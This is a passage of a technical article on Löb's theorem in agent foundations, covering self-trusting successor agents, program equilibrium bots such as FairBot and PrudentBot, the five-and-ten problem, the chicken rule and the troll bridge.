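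These theories are consistent if ZFC is. Suppose some number z encoded a proof of 0=1 from ZFC. The new axioms of T_z would be true because their first part is false, so T_z would be sound. The theory before it adds only trust in T_z, so it would also be sound, and so on back to T₀. If ZFC is consistent, no ordinary number encodes such a proof. But by the second incompleteness theorem, some model of set theory has an "infinite" z that does, and one model is enough to prove the theories' consistency.

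However, every theory in the sequence proves that ZFC is inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent, they are all unsound, in the same way as PA plus "PA is inconsistent". They also fail the button test. An agent that uses Tₙ can prove that waiting is acceptable, because it trusts the agent that uses Tₙ₊₁, so every agent waits. The agents all believe that someone will press the button, and in the model just described someone does, at an "infinite" time.

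Fallenstein later found an endless sequence of sound theories by restricting what each one trusts. Each theory trusts the next only about sentences of the form "for every number m, such-and-such holds", where a program can check each case. "At no time does the agent destroy the world" has this form, but "at some time someone presses the button" does not, so the argument for waiting fails. Fallenstein and Soares show that an agent under this restriction can still compare total rewards, provided that it discounts later rewards at a known, computable rate. The reward remaining after any given time then has a known upper limit, so the claim that one action does at least as well as another reduces to checkable claims about finite periods.

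### An undetermined parameter

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other construction, parametric polymorphism, lets every generation use the same theory. Add to the language a constant κ that stands for some natural number, without an axiom to fix which. Then add this axiom for every formula F(x):

If κ > 0 and T proves F(κ), then F(κ−1).

Here T is the whole theory, including these axioms, and trusting a proof lowers κ by 1. T is consistent because its theorems are true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new axioms are true because their first part is false, so all theorems are true. If all theorems are true when κ is k, then the new axioms, and therefore all theorems, are true when κ is k+1. T proves that it is consistent if κ > 0, but it doesn't prove κ > 0, so it doesn't prove its own consistency.

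Suppose the goal is to keep the world safe, and each agent acts only on a proof that its action keeps the world safe for the next κ steps. The successor will have such a proof when it acts, one step from now. The axiom lets the parent conclude that the world will be safe for κ−1 steps from then on. If the parent can also prove that building the successor keeps the world safe for one step, it has a proof of safety for all κ steps and may build the successor. The successor has the same theory and rule, so the chain can continue indefinitely.

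In the button example, the parent can prove only "if κ > 0, someone will press it". This doesn't justify waiting, so the paradox doesn't arise, but an agent with such a goal also cannot use this argument to justify delegating. Even for safety, the parent's conclusion is weaker than one would want, because it covers an unspecified number of steps, and someone reasoning outside T has to add that the proof holds for every number.

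### Weaver's assertibility predicate

Weaver changes what an agent may count as a reason to act. Suppose that an agent may act once it has established φ, and that an assistant reasoning in T reports a proof of φ. The agent can conclude □φ, that T proves φ, but not φ itself, so it has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it already knows the check will succeed. Letting □φ permit whatever φ permits isn't enough, because the agent might prove "φ or □φ" without being able to prove either half. It might also prove that T proves F(n) for each number n and still be unable to prove that every number has F. For example, let F(n) be "n is not the code of a proof of 0=1 from T". T proves that it proves every instance, since either F(n) is true and T can verify it by computation, or F(n) is false, in which case T is inconsistent and proves everything. But "every number has F" means that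 T is consistent, which T cannot prove.

So Weaver adds a predicate As(φ), "φ is assertible", meaning that a perfect rational justification for φ exists, whether or not it is a proof in a particular system. The axioms include

- **Capture:** φ → As(φ).
- **Distribution:** As(φ → ψ) → (As(φ) → As(ψ)).
- **Generalisation:** every number n has As(F(n)) exactly when As(every number has F).

A last axiom makes the system's other axioms assertible. The system can then follow any proof line by line to prove that all its theorems are assertible. The example in the previous paragraph shows that it also proves that its own consistency is assertible.

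Weaver leaves out As(φ) → φ, a choice Ahrenbach put off, because it would imply that every justification is sound, including those that rely on it. Leaving it out blocks the Knower argument. Take a sentence L with L ↔ ¬As(L). Assuming L gives As(L) by capture and also ¬As(L), so L is false. With As(L) → L, we could then derive ¬As(L), and therefore L, a contradiction. The logic must also be intuitionistic, meaning that it doesn't assume "φ or not φ" for sentences containing As. With that assumption, the system would prove As(0=1).

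The agent then follows a new rule, under which As(φ) permits any action that φ permits. The rule covers the assistant's report, "φ or □φ", and the general statement about numbers. Its support is a theorem that Weaver proves from outside the system: if the arithmetic that the system starts from is sound, the system does not prove any false sentence of arithmetic to be assertible. The axioms alone don't justify the rule, since they would all be true even if every sentence were assertible.

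The starting theory must be sound. If it is PA plus "PA is inconsistent", the system proves As(0=1) and, by distribution, As(φ) for every φ, so the new rule lets the agent do anything. FairBot could still cooperate while reasoning in that theory, because it acted only on proofs of φ itself.

Building a successor that acts by itself is harder, because the parent has to approve all its decisions at once. If the successor acts on a proof that its action makes G assertible, the parent can prove only that building the successor makes it assertible that G is assertible. Each generation adds another "assertible". To handle this, Weaver uses a sequence of constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, ..., with axioms that make each constant 1 larger than the next. Agent i acts on a proof that its action leads to G with κᵢ "assertibles" in front. Since κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, the first agent's rule allows exactly one more "assertible"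 than the second's, and the same holds for each later agent and its successor.

No natural numbers can satisfy all these axioms, because natural numbers cannot decrease forever. The axioms are still consistent, because any finite set of them can be satisfied. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number and doubts that a more standard solution exists. The construction does not prevent procrastination. The parent needs to know only that its successor will act under its own rule, and building another successor counts as acting. Every agent may therefore build the next while none achieves G. Weaver also mentions a more modest option, in which the second agent may prove theorems but may not act.

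### Trust in what the proofs mean

Rogers, in *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, argues that these constructions answer the wrong question. The symbols of a formal language have no meaning of their own, so to use a proof, an agent needs a semantic map that connects formulas to things in its environment. Whether its proofs lead to truths depends on this map. A chess program whose rules omit castling will reason correctly from those rules to false conclusions about the game. No proof inside the logic can rule out this kind of error, with or without Löb's theorem.

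Every agent that acts on proofs therefore already believes, without proof, that its logic is sound under its semantic map. Rogers argues that this belief applies equally to other agents' valid proofs in the same logic, so the parent can rely on its successor's conclusions as it relies on its own.

Demski replied under the post with a dilemma. If the parent's belief becomes an axiom, the parent is using a stronger logic, and it can trust agents that use the old logic but not agents that share the new axiom. If the belief doesn't become an axiom, the proofs of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff apply to the parent exactly as before. Demski asked several times what the new agent would do differently. Rogers answered that the agent's reasoning doesn't change, and that the demand for a proof of soundness should be dropped. Demski later conceded having insisted too stubbornly on a definition of trust that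 makes the obstacle unavoidable.

Philosophers of mathematics call a similar idea implicit commitment. Accepting a theory seems to commit a person to its soundness. *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment* (Halbach, 2026) starts from the five-line argument against making this commitment an axiom.

Rogers is right that acting on a proof doesn't require a proof that proofs are reliable. An agent whose rule allows it to act on □φ as it would on φ can use an assistant's theorems, as Weaver also saw. But the parent in the original model acts only on a proof that its action leads to G, and it has no such proof about building the successor, whatever it believes about meaning. Rogers doesn't supply a different rule under which that belief would make a difference. Such a rule would also have to handle chains of successors and the button.

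### Agents that maximise expected utility

Another approach drops the requirement of proof. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski asks which properties of agents "tile", meaning that if predecessor and successor both have them, no self-modification will change them. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, 2025) gives some first results for agents that maximise expected utility under Wei Dai's updateless decision theory.

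An updateless agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned which situation it was in. Suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads it asks you for $10, and on tails it gives you $100 if you would have paid on heads. Once you have seen heads, paying only loses you $10. But before the flip, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average, so an updateless agent pays. Agents that follow more usual decision theories refuse, even though they would have wanted to commit to paying before the flip, and this gives them a reason to modify themselves. An updateless agent seems to have no such reason, and the theorems give the conditions under which this holds.

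One of the theory's two versions, UDT 1.1, chooses a whole policy at once, which means a response to every possible observation. There is a short proof that if a policy's utility depends only on how the agent ends up behaving, and not on whether it got there by modifying itself, then for every policy that involves self-modification there is an equally good one that doesn't. But this agent plans all its behaviour in a single calculation and never has to trust a later decision, whereas Yudkowsky and Herreshoff required a result about trust to allow for a successor whose choices the parent cannot predict.

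UDT 1.0 chooses its response to each observation separately, and so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose that an agent must press a red or a green button on two occasions and forgets the first before the second. It receives $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it expects its other self to press red, it presses red. An agent with problems of this kind has reason to turn itself into UDT 1.1, so a theorem about UDT 1.0 has to exclude them. The main theorem makes five assumptions:

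| Assumption | Content |
|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | A self-modification fixes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and that response is not itself a self-modification. |
| Fine-grained fairness | Modifying oneself is worth as much as only pretending to, if the agent would give the fixed response anyway. |
| Faith in joint argmax | If the agent leaves its other response to its own calculation of the best pair of responses, it expects at least the value of the best pair. |
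| Action coordination | The agent is certain that the response it would calculate for the other observation alone is also part of the best pair. |
| Knowledge of decision procedure | The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it need not know what it will do. |

Suppose a robot could solder its own circuits so that it leaves the building whenever an alarm sounds. Fairness implies that soldering has the same expected utility as pretending to solder and leaving at the alarm anyway. That pair of responses is worth no more than the best pair. Faith in joint argmax implies that the robot expects to do at least as well as the best pair if it responds to the alarm with whatever its calculation of the best pair recommends. Action coordination implies that a calculation about the alarm alone would recommend the same response. The robot is already certain that it will follow this calculation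 about the alarm, so assuming that it does doesn't change any expected utility. Soldering is therefore worth no more than the best action the robot can take now without modifying itself.

The theorem shows only that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, though it may be indifferent. Löb's theorem doesn't block the argument, because the agent compares expectations and needs no proof that its later choices are good. But the argument assumes faith in joint argmax, which largely takes the place of the trust axiom used by the agents that rely on proofs. *Understanding Trust* compares this faith to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. That is close to logical omniscience, which means knowing all the consequences of one's beliefs. The assumptions also refer to the agent's expectations about its own expectations, and the paper leaves open how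 to define these without the usual problems of self-reference.

### Doing without omniscience

The paper's plan for a more realistic theorem starts from logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to sentences before one can prove or refute them. Logical induction fits badly with updatelessness, because an updateless agent acts on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs, formed before it has done much computation, can be almost anything. The agent should therefore use what it later works out whenever that is an advantage. For example, suppose the coin in the predictor's game is biased and you see some trial flips beforehand. If the predictor takes those flips into account when it considers what you would have done, you should use them too, and pay only if the chance of heads seems to be below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the trial flips you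 might have seen, you should ignore them. How to extend this to things an agent learns by calculation is an open problem, and the paper offers only conjectures.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* goes further, first by letting the agent misjudge the value of its later choice by up to some amount ε. The rest of the proof doesn't magnify this error, so a self-modification can look better than the best alternative by at most ε. The document then considers an agent that faces its decision repeatedly and learns from the rewards. Under suitable conditions on its learning, the errors at all stages of the proof shrink to zero on average over the rounds, and so does the apparent advantage of modifying itself.

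This version still needs two assumptions about the decision problem. First, one response must be best whatever the agent does at the other observation, which excludes the red and green buttons. Second, the agent's choice in one place must carry no information about its choice in the other. Otherwise, the worse action can have the higher expected utility. Suppose one action yields 0.9 or 0.2, depending on the agent's other response, and a second action yields 0.8 or 0.1. The first is better by 0.1 either way. But if taking the first is a sign of the bad response elsewhere and taking the second is a sign of the good one, the first has an expected utility of 0.2 and the second 0.8. The document can replace the second assumption with a weaker one, that the agent's actual choice is best against every response it might give elsewhere. It also proposes dropping both assumptions for an agent that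 is obliged to explore.

An average that tends to zero is a weak guarantee for an irreversible decision. It allows rare rounds in which self-modification looks much better than it is, and one such round may be enough for the agent to make a bad change. *Understanding Trust* notes that an agent cannot learn how good a permanent change to infinitely many of its responses is, because it can never observe all the consequences.

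## What follows if proving that it will act makes an agent act?

The obedience axiom, □(A=1) → A=1, has the form that Löb's theorem requires, so if T proves the axiom, T also proves A=1. For example, T can prove obedience for the three-line program that searches for a proof of A=1, using the program's text. T therefore proves A=1, the search finds the proof, and the program outputs 1 without reaching its last line, "otherwise, output 2".

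The proof gives no reason to prefer 1. Suppose doing 1 costs the agent $1,000 and doing 2 earns it $1,000. Neither the program nor Löb's proof depends on these payoffs, so the agent still does 1. If we rewrite the program to search for a proof of A=2 and output 2 when it finds one, the agent does 2 by the same argument.

This is surprising because the program's text seems to allow two outcomes. Either T proves A=1 and the agent does 1, or T doesn't prove A=1 and the agent does 2. Löb's theorem rules out the second. Barasz and colleagues trace the asymmetry to the program's "positive criterion for action", meaning that it acts on finding a proof, not on failing to find one.

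### Obedience for both actions

An agent that carries out whatever it proves it will do might want two axioms:

- □(A=1) → A=1
- □(A=2) → A=2

Löb's theorem applies to each obedience axiom, so T proves both A=1 and A=2. Since A can't equal both, T is inconsistent. Either axiom alone would be harmless. If T has no other information about A, adding the obedience axiom for 1 is equivalent to adding A=1.

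The two axioms look like a description of a perfectly ordinary machine, so it is worth writing the machine down:

```
search for a proof in T that A = 1; if there is one, output 1
search for a proof in T that A = 2; if there is one, output 2
otherwise, output 1
```

From this text T can prove obedience for 1, as before. For 2 it can prove only the weaker sentence that if T proves A=2 and does not prove A=1, then A=2. Since T proves obedience for 1, it proves A=1 by Löb's theorem. It then also proves □(A=1), so the condition in the weaker sentence fails and that sentence implies nothing about A=2.

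If T is consistent, full obedience for 2 is still true of this program, because T has no proof of A=2. But T can't prove that full obedience for 2 holds. T proves A=1, so if it also proved full obedience for 2, it would prove ¬□(A=2). That would prove T's own consistency, since an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says a consistent T can't do this.

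If we swap the first two lines, the agent does 2, so the order of search alone determines what it does. But a proof may use any axiom at any point, so neither obedience axiom takes precedence over the other. To specify with axioms what the program does, we have to write the precedence into the axiom for 2.

In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) finds the same restriction for agents that search for proofs about the payoffs of their actions. Such an agent needs to know a good deal about its search order to infer from the existence of a proof that it will find that proof. If it could always make this inference, it could prove that it will take one action and also prove that it will take another instead, so PA would be inconsistent.

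A program might also go through all strings once and act on the first proof it finds of either A=1 or A=2. It then acts on a proof of A=1 only if no proof of A=2 comes earlier. If T is consistent, this condition never excludes a proof of A=1. But T can't prove its own consistency, so T can't use this fact to drop the condition and derive obedience. More generally, Halbach and Visser point out in *Self-Reference in Arithmetic I* that the properties of a sentence that seems to assert its own provability depend on which formula expresses "provable", on the coding, and on how one constructs the sentence.

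### The effect of a negation

The definition of the three-line program amounts to A=1 ↔ □(A=1). This makes A=1 a sentence of the kind Henkin asked about, and T proves it. Now insert a negation:

A=1 ↔ ¬□(A=1)

A program that outputs 2 if it finds a proof of A=1, and outputs 1 otherwise, satisfies defiance instead of obedience. For this program, A=1 is a Gödel sentence. If T proved A=1, it would also prove □(A=1) by necessitation, and therefore A=2, which contradicts A=1. So if T is consistent, it does not prove A=1, and the agent does 1. "I will do 1" is therefore true but unprovable in T.

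A version of this program with a length limit checks every string of up to k characters, finds no proof of A=1, and outputs 1. By tracing the whole run, T can prove that the search fails and that A=1. But this proof must be longer than k characters, since otherwise the search would have found it.

### Two programs that read each other

The same reasoning applies to two agents that base their actions on proofs about each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each receives 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 3 and the other nothing. Whatever the other does, each player does better by defecting, so the standard prediction is that both defect.

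Suppose the players are programs, and each receives the other's source code before it chooses. A program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but then two such programs would defect against each other if one had an extra comment in its code. It could run the other program to see what it does, but if both do this, neither ever finishes. FairBot instead cooperates if it can prove in T that the other program will. If T is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

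To see what two FairBots do, let X be "the first cooperates with the second" and Y "the second cooperates with the first". T proves each of these lines:

1. □Y → X, and □X → Y (from the programs' texts)
2. □(X and Y) → (□X and □Y) (a proof of both gives a proof of each)
3. □(X and Y) → (X and Y) (from 1 and 2)
4. X and Y (Löb's theorem)

Line 3 is an obedience sentence for a joint action. Both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev. The derivation doesn't assume that the programs have the same text, so they can be written in different programming languages.

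Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots with a length limit would do. None reasoned correctly at first. Most expected each program to wait for the other until both searches ran out. Others guessed cooperation, but for the invalid reason that it would be better for both.

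That reason fails because the proof doesn't use the payoffs. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) illustrates this with a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. It looks more generous than FairBot, which defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation. But the four lines above, with "defects" in place of "cooperates", show that two of the generous programs defect against each other.

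FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it would gain by defecting. LaVictoire and colleagues consider this a flaw. Their example is someone with a cold deciding whether to go out and infect other people. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus cooperates, but nobody would feel obliged to cooperate in return by spreading it.

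PrudentBot, an alternative to FairBot, cooperates if it can prove both that the other program cooperates with it and that the other program defects against one that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and defects against unconditional cooperators. It looks for the second proof in PA+1 because FairBot defects against a constant defector only when FairBot's own proof search fails, and PA can't prove that the search fails.

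### Löb's theorem with a length limit

For programs that stop searching at some length, the results above need a bounded version of Löb's theorem. Critch proved one. Write □ₖφ for "T has a proof of φ with at most k characters", and let p(k) be a statement about the number k, such as "the three-line program with limit k outputs 1". The theorem has this form:

If T proves "for every k, □ₖp(k) → p(k)", then for some threshold K, T proves "for every k greater than K, p(k)".

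The proof follows Löb's but also tracks the lengths of proofs. It starts from a statement ψ(k) that is equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)", where g(k) is much smaller than k. Combining two proofs roughly adds their lengths, and proving that a proof exists takes a longer proof than the original. All of this has to fit within k characters.

The last step is to prove in T that ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters. This is possible because a single proof covers ψ(k) for all sufficiently large k. That proof has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular k adds little more than the digits of k, which number ten when k is a billion. The theorem therefore concerns a family of programs, one for each k. If the limit is too small, the three-line program finds no proof and outputs 2.

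Critch then shows that two different programs cooperate if each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will. Each program's proof-search limit must be large enough and must increase with the length of the other's source code, since longer programs take longer to reason about.

Searching all strings in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. But each program here looks for proofs of only one sentence, so the order in which it tries the strings doesn't affect the result. Critch and colleagues point out that if both programs tried the right proof first, they would cooperate within a fraction of a second.

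### A pair that Löb's theorem does not settle

Critch and colleagues left open what happens when their two kinds of program meet. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, by Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), calls them DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation", FairBot with a limit) and CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection").

| Program | Looks for a proof that | If it finds one | If not |
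|---|---|---|---|
| DupocBot | CupodBot cooperates | cooperates | defects |
| CupodBot | DupocBot defects | defects | cooperates |

Neither program's proof search makes itself succeed. A proof that CupodBot cooperates would make DupocBot cooperate, but DupocBot's cooperation would not make CupodBot cooperate. Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Symmetry doesn't prove this, because exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other but leaves the proof checker unchanged. If the proof system represents cooperation by 0 and defection by 1, a proof about 0 may have no counterpart of the same length about 1.

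Duclaux and colleagues avoid this problem with a proof system, S, in which the exchange does work. S is PA with two new constants, c for cooperation and d for defection, and an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, without fixing which. The length of a proof is its number of symbols. Exchanging c and d throughout a valid proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length. An ordinary code number for a program would stay the same when the actions inside the program are exchanged, so Duclaux and colleagues construct program names that change with the actions.

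It follows that "CupodBot cooperates" has a proof within the limit exactly when "DupocBot defects" has one, so the two searches succeed or fail together. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though there was a proof in S that it cooperates, which is impossible because S is sound. Both searches therefore fail, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, as conjectured. This holds for every k, but the argument is about S and doesn't carry over to a system that assigns the actions fixed numbers.

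The paper also corrects a claim by Critch and colleagues that a program called DIMCID cooperates with a program that always cooperates. DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". The "if" is the material conditional, so the sentence is true whenever DIMCID defects, and a proof that DIMCID defects quickly yields a proof of the sentence, which makes DIMCID defect. DIMCID is therefore obedient too, and by the bounded version of Löb's theorem it defects against every opponent once its limit is large enough.

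Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted program verifies every step of a proof. The formalisation has about 159,000 lines, most of them written by AI models. A reader who trusts Lean and the logic library the formalisation uses needs to examine only ten definitions. The work also removes an assumption from the bounded theorem. Critch and colleagues had assumed that a proof that checks another proof is longer by at most a constant factor. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound for S, a polynomial of degree 16, which is enough because the argument checks only proofs that are very short compared with k.

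### When an outcome depends on a failed search

Some outcomes remain open because they depend on how long it takes to prove that a search fails. For example, CupodTrollBot searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot. It defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. Against DupocBot this search fails, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. DupocBot will cooperate too if it can prove within k symbols that CupodTrollBot cooperates.

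S easily proves that DupocBot is not CupodBot. If CupodTrollBot's search succeeded anyway, S would prove a contradiction in roughly k symbols. DupocBot therefore needs a short proof that S has no such contradiction. For any given n, S can prove by a finite check that no contradiction has a proof of at most n symbols. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that such a proof needs at least n^ε symbols, for some ε > 0. As far as Duclaux and colleagues know, it is an open question whether about n symbols are enough. If DupocBot finds a proof within its limit, both programs cooperate. If it doesn't, DupocBot defects while CupodTrollBot cooperates.

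PrudentBot with a length limit has the same problem. In the version that Duclaux and colleagues construct, two PrudentBots cooperate if they can find short enough proofs that the relevant searches fail, and otherwise both defect. According to the paper, PrudentBot without limits could use PA+1 to prove that the searches fail, but with limits it can only move to a larger limit, not a stronger system. That seems too pessimistic, because a limited program could still run its second check in S plus the axiom "S is consistent", where the failure of the search has a short proof. For PrudentBot, the difficulty seems to come from making every program search in S alone.

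## Should an agent be kept from predicting its own choice?

An agent that only compares payoffs can fall under Löb's theorem too, even if no line of its program mentions predictions of its own action. Suppose a $5 bill and a $10 bill lie on a table and the agent may take one. Let A=1 mean that it takes the $5, A=2 that it takes the $10, and U the number of dollars it gets. So U=5 if A=1, and U=10 if A=2. Demski and Garrabrant discuss this "five-and-ten problem" with a program like the following:

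```
search for proofs in T of sentences of the form
   "if A=1 then U=x, and if A=2 then U=y", with x and y from 0, 5 and 10
if the search finds one with x greater than y, output 1
otherwise, output 2
```

The program takes the $5 only if it has proved that the $5 is better. If it searches long enough, it finds such a proof and takes the $5, although one would expect it to find none and take the $10.

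Let S be the sentence "if A=1 then U=5, and if A=2 then U=0", and suppose that T proves S. The search then finds a sentence with x greater than y, and the program outputs 1. The first half of S is true because the agent gets $5, and the second half is true because A=2 is false. So S is true. This argument uses only the program and the payoffs, so T proves □S → S. By Löb's theorem, T proves S, and the agent takes the $5.

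Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The proof is valid, and its conclusion is true of an agent that takes the $5, but "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is a bad reason not to take the $10. More thinking doesn't correct the mistake, and neither does experience, since the agent never takes the $10 and so never finds out what it would have got.

This agent is effectively the three-line obedient program. S is true if A=1 and false if A=2, so T proves that S is equivalent to A=1. In the other sentences with x greater than y, doing 1 yields $10 and doing 2 yields $5 or nothing, and these sentences are false whatever the agent does. So when the agent searches for a reason to take the $5, it is in effect searching for a proof that it takes the $5.

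People also have odd beliefs about actions they know they won't take. Someone who is certain to take the $10 might think, "I'd have to be blind to take the $5." This belief is harmless because it is about the worse option, whereas the formal agent's odd belief is about the better one.

### Fair searches, doubt and experiment

The program above treats its two actions unequally, because the $10 is the default. A fairer program would look for a provable payoff for each action, trying short proofs first, and then take the better action. It takes the $10 here, since the true payoffs follow almost immediately from the description of the problem. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that spurious proofs can be short too. If the same payoffs were hard to work out, the spurious proofs would hardly get longer, and the agent might find one first. *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*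 (Nesov, 2012) adds that a proof system could list the spurious sentences first and still be correct, because an agent that acted on them would make them true.

An agent that reasons with probabilities usually evaluates an action by the payoff it expects if it takes that action. If it is certain that it won't, the calculation divides zero by zero. The agent can avoid this by keeping a little doubt about its own hardware, but the resulting expectations can still be unreasonable. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to turn out badly because an agent with damaged circuits would do other harmful things as well, and if it goes left for this reason alone, it has not compared the paths themselves.

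Another option is to make the agent try each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict. This gives it experience of each, but an action can have different consequences when it is a rare exception than when it is a settled habit. Suppose an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer may overlook a small chance of a random theft but would not hire an agent that steals as a policy. The agent's experiments would therefore make stealing look better than it is.

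### Doing the opposite of what one proves

The best-known remedy is a program that does the opposite of any action it proves it will take. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Vladimir Slepnev calls this "playing chicken with the universe", and others call it the chicken rule. Nisan (2012), in *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents*, writes out the proofs for an agent that reasons in PA. With the actions numbered as before, its definition is:

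```
if PA proves A=1, output 2
if PA proves A=2, output 1
if, for some numbers a > b, PA proves
   "if A=1 then U=a, and if A=2 then U=b", output 1
otherwise, output 2
```

The definition mentions A, so it needs the diagonal lemma. Nisan's first lemma has four parts, where PA+1 is again PA with the axiom "PA is consistent":

1. If PA proves A=1, then PA is inconsistent. As with the earlier program that outputs 2 if it finds a proof of A=1, PA would prove A=2 as well.
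2. If PA is inconsistent, then A=2. PA then proves A=1, so the first line applies.
3. If PA proves A=2, then PA+1 is inconsistent. PA would also prove □(A=2), and the second line gives A=1 in that case unless PA proves A=1 too. Since PA proves that A is not 1, it would prove □(A=1) as well, and hence □⊥. This contradicts the extra axiom of PA+1.
4. If PA is consistent but PA+1 is not, then A=1. PA would then prove its own inconsistency and so, by part 2, A=2. The first line doesn't apply to a consistent PA, but the second does.

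Nisan assumes that PA+1 is consistent, which it is if the axioms of PA are true. Parts 1 and 3 then imply that PA proves neither A=1 nor A=2, so the agent never has a proof to defy.

The first two lines still matter because they change what PA can prove. In the five-and-ten problem, PA proves "if A=2 then U=10" from the description of the problem. If it also proved "if A=2 then U=0", it would prove that A is not 2, which the lemma rules out. So PA cannot prove spurious payoffs, and the agent takes the $10. More generally, Nisan shows that when payoffs depend only on the agent's own action, the agent chooses 1 exactly when 1 has the higher payoff.

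The rule still allows the agent to prove conditional statements about itself. Nisan has two of these agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and the other player gets −1. PA proves that the agents make the same choice, without proving that either cooperates. Each agent can therefore prove that it gets 1 if it cooperates and 0 if it defects, so both cooperate. Nesov suggests that controlling an event may mean being unable to predict it by itself but able to predict it given one's own action.

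### When defiance axioms are consistent

Nisan's result requires more than the consistency of T. Suppose the agent reasons in PA plus "PA is inconsistent", a theory that is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. By part 2 of the lemma, this theory proves A=2, so the agent does 1 whatever the payoffs, and in the five-and-ten problem it takes the $5.

As with obedience, the order of the lines matters. From the definition, PA derives the defiance axiom □(A=1) → A=2. For the other action, it derives only the weaker sentence that if PA proves A=2 and does not prove A=1, then A=1. Because PA already derives both sentences, adding them as axioms cannot make it inconsistent.

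Someone who decreed defiance for both actions in full would get a different result:

- □(A=1) → A=2
- □(A=2) → A=1

Suppose T includes both defiance axioms, □(A=1) → A=2 and □(A=2) → A=1. If T were inconsistent, it would prove both A=1 and A=2, and the axioms would then imply that A is both 2 and 1. T can therefore prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent. Full defiance for both actions thus fails in the same way as full obedience for both. Either axiom alone can be added without contradiction to a consistent theory that leaves A open. For example, such a theory stays consistent when A=2 is added, and A=2 implies □(A=1) → A=2.

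### Agents with limited time

Nobody could run Nisan's agent, because no program can always determine whether PA proves a given sentence. Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* gives the agent an imaginary device that answers such questions. T can always prove the output of a real program that halts, so such a program can at most avoid finding the proof before it decides.

Nesov shows how to arrange this when the true payoffs have short proofs, of at most L characters, that don't depend on how the agent works. The agent first checks all proofs of up to somewhat more than 2L characters and defies any prediction of its action that it finds. If a spurious payoff for doing 2 also had a proof of at most L characters, combining it with the proof of the true payoff would give a proof that A is not 2, only slightly longer than 2L characters. The agent would find this proof and do 2, which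 is impossible if T is sound. So the agent finds the true payoffs before any spurious ones.

The programmer has to know L in advance. A reader pointed out that the limit is part of the program, so raising it could lengthen the proofs it is supposed to cover. Nesov agreed that this could happen in general, but not when the payoff proofs don't use the agent's code. *A model of UDT without proof limits* lets the program find L. The program searches until it has proved a payoff for each action, sets L to the length of the longest proof it used, and then looks for predictions of its own action with proofs shorter than, say, 10 to the power L. If it finds none, it takes the action with the best payoff.

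Keeping an agent from predicting its own choice may not be enough if it can predict someone who predicts it. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expects the agent also to take an open box with $1,000. If the agent has far more computing power than the predictor, it can work out what the predictor did, and taking both boxes then always looks better by $1,000. The predictor can foresee this, so it leaves the closed box empty. Nesov proposes that the agent should take both boxes if it quickly proves that the predictor expects it to take one. Defying the prediction in that case would stop the agent from working out the prediction too early. Nesov left a proof that this works as an open problem.

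### The troll bridge

The chicken rule also creates a problem. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow the bridge up if the agent crosses and T is inconsistent. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up −10, and staying behind 0. *Troll Bridge* credits the results about this problem to Sam Eisenstat. An earlier version, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, has no troll and looks more like five-and-ten. One action yields 5, and the other yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if not.

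Let A=1 mean that the agent crosses and A=2 that it stays. If T proves that it stays, it crosses. Otherwise it crosses only if T proves a higher payoff for crossing than for staying. Let Q be the sentence "if A=1 then U=−10". The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose that T proves Q and that the agent crosses.
2. It crosses either because T proves that it stays, or because T proves a payoff for crossing higher than 0.
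3. If T proves such a payoff, then together with Q it proves that the agent doesn't cross. So T proves A=2 in both cases.
4. By the chicken rule, T then also proves A=1, so T is inconsistent.
5. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and U=−10.

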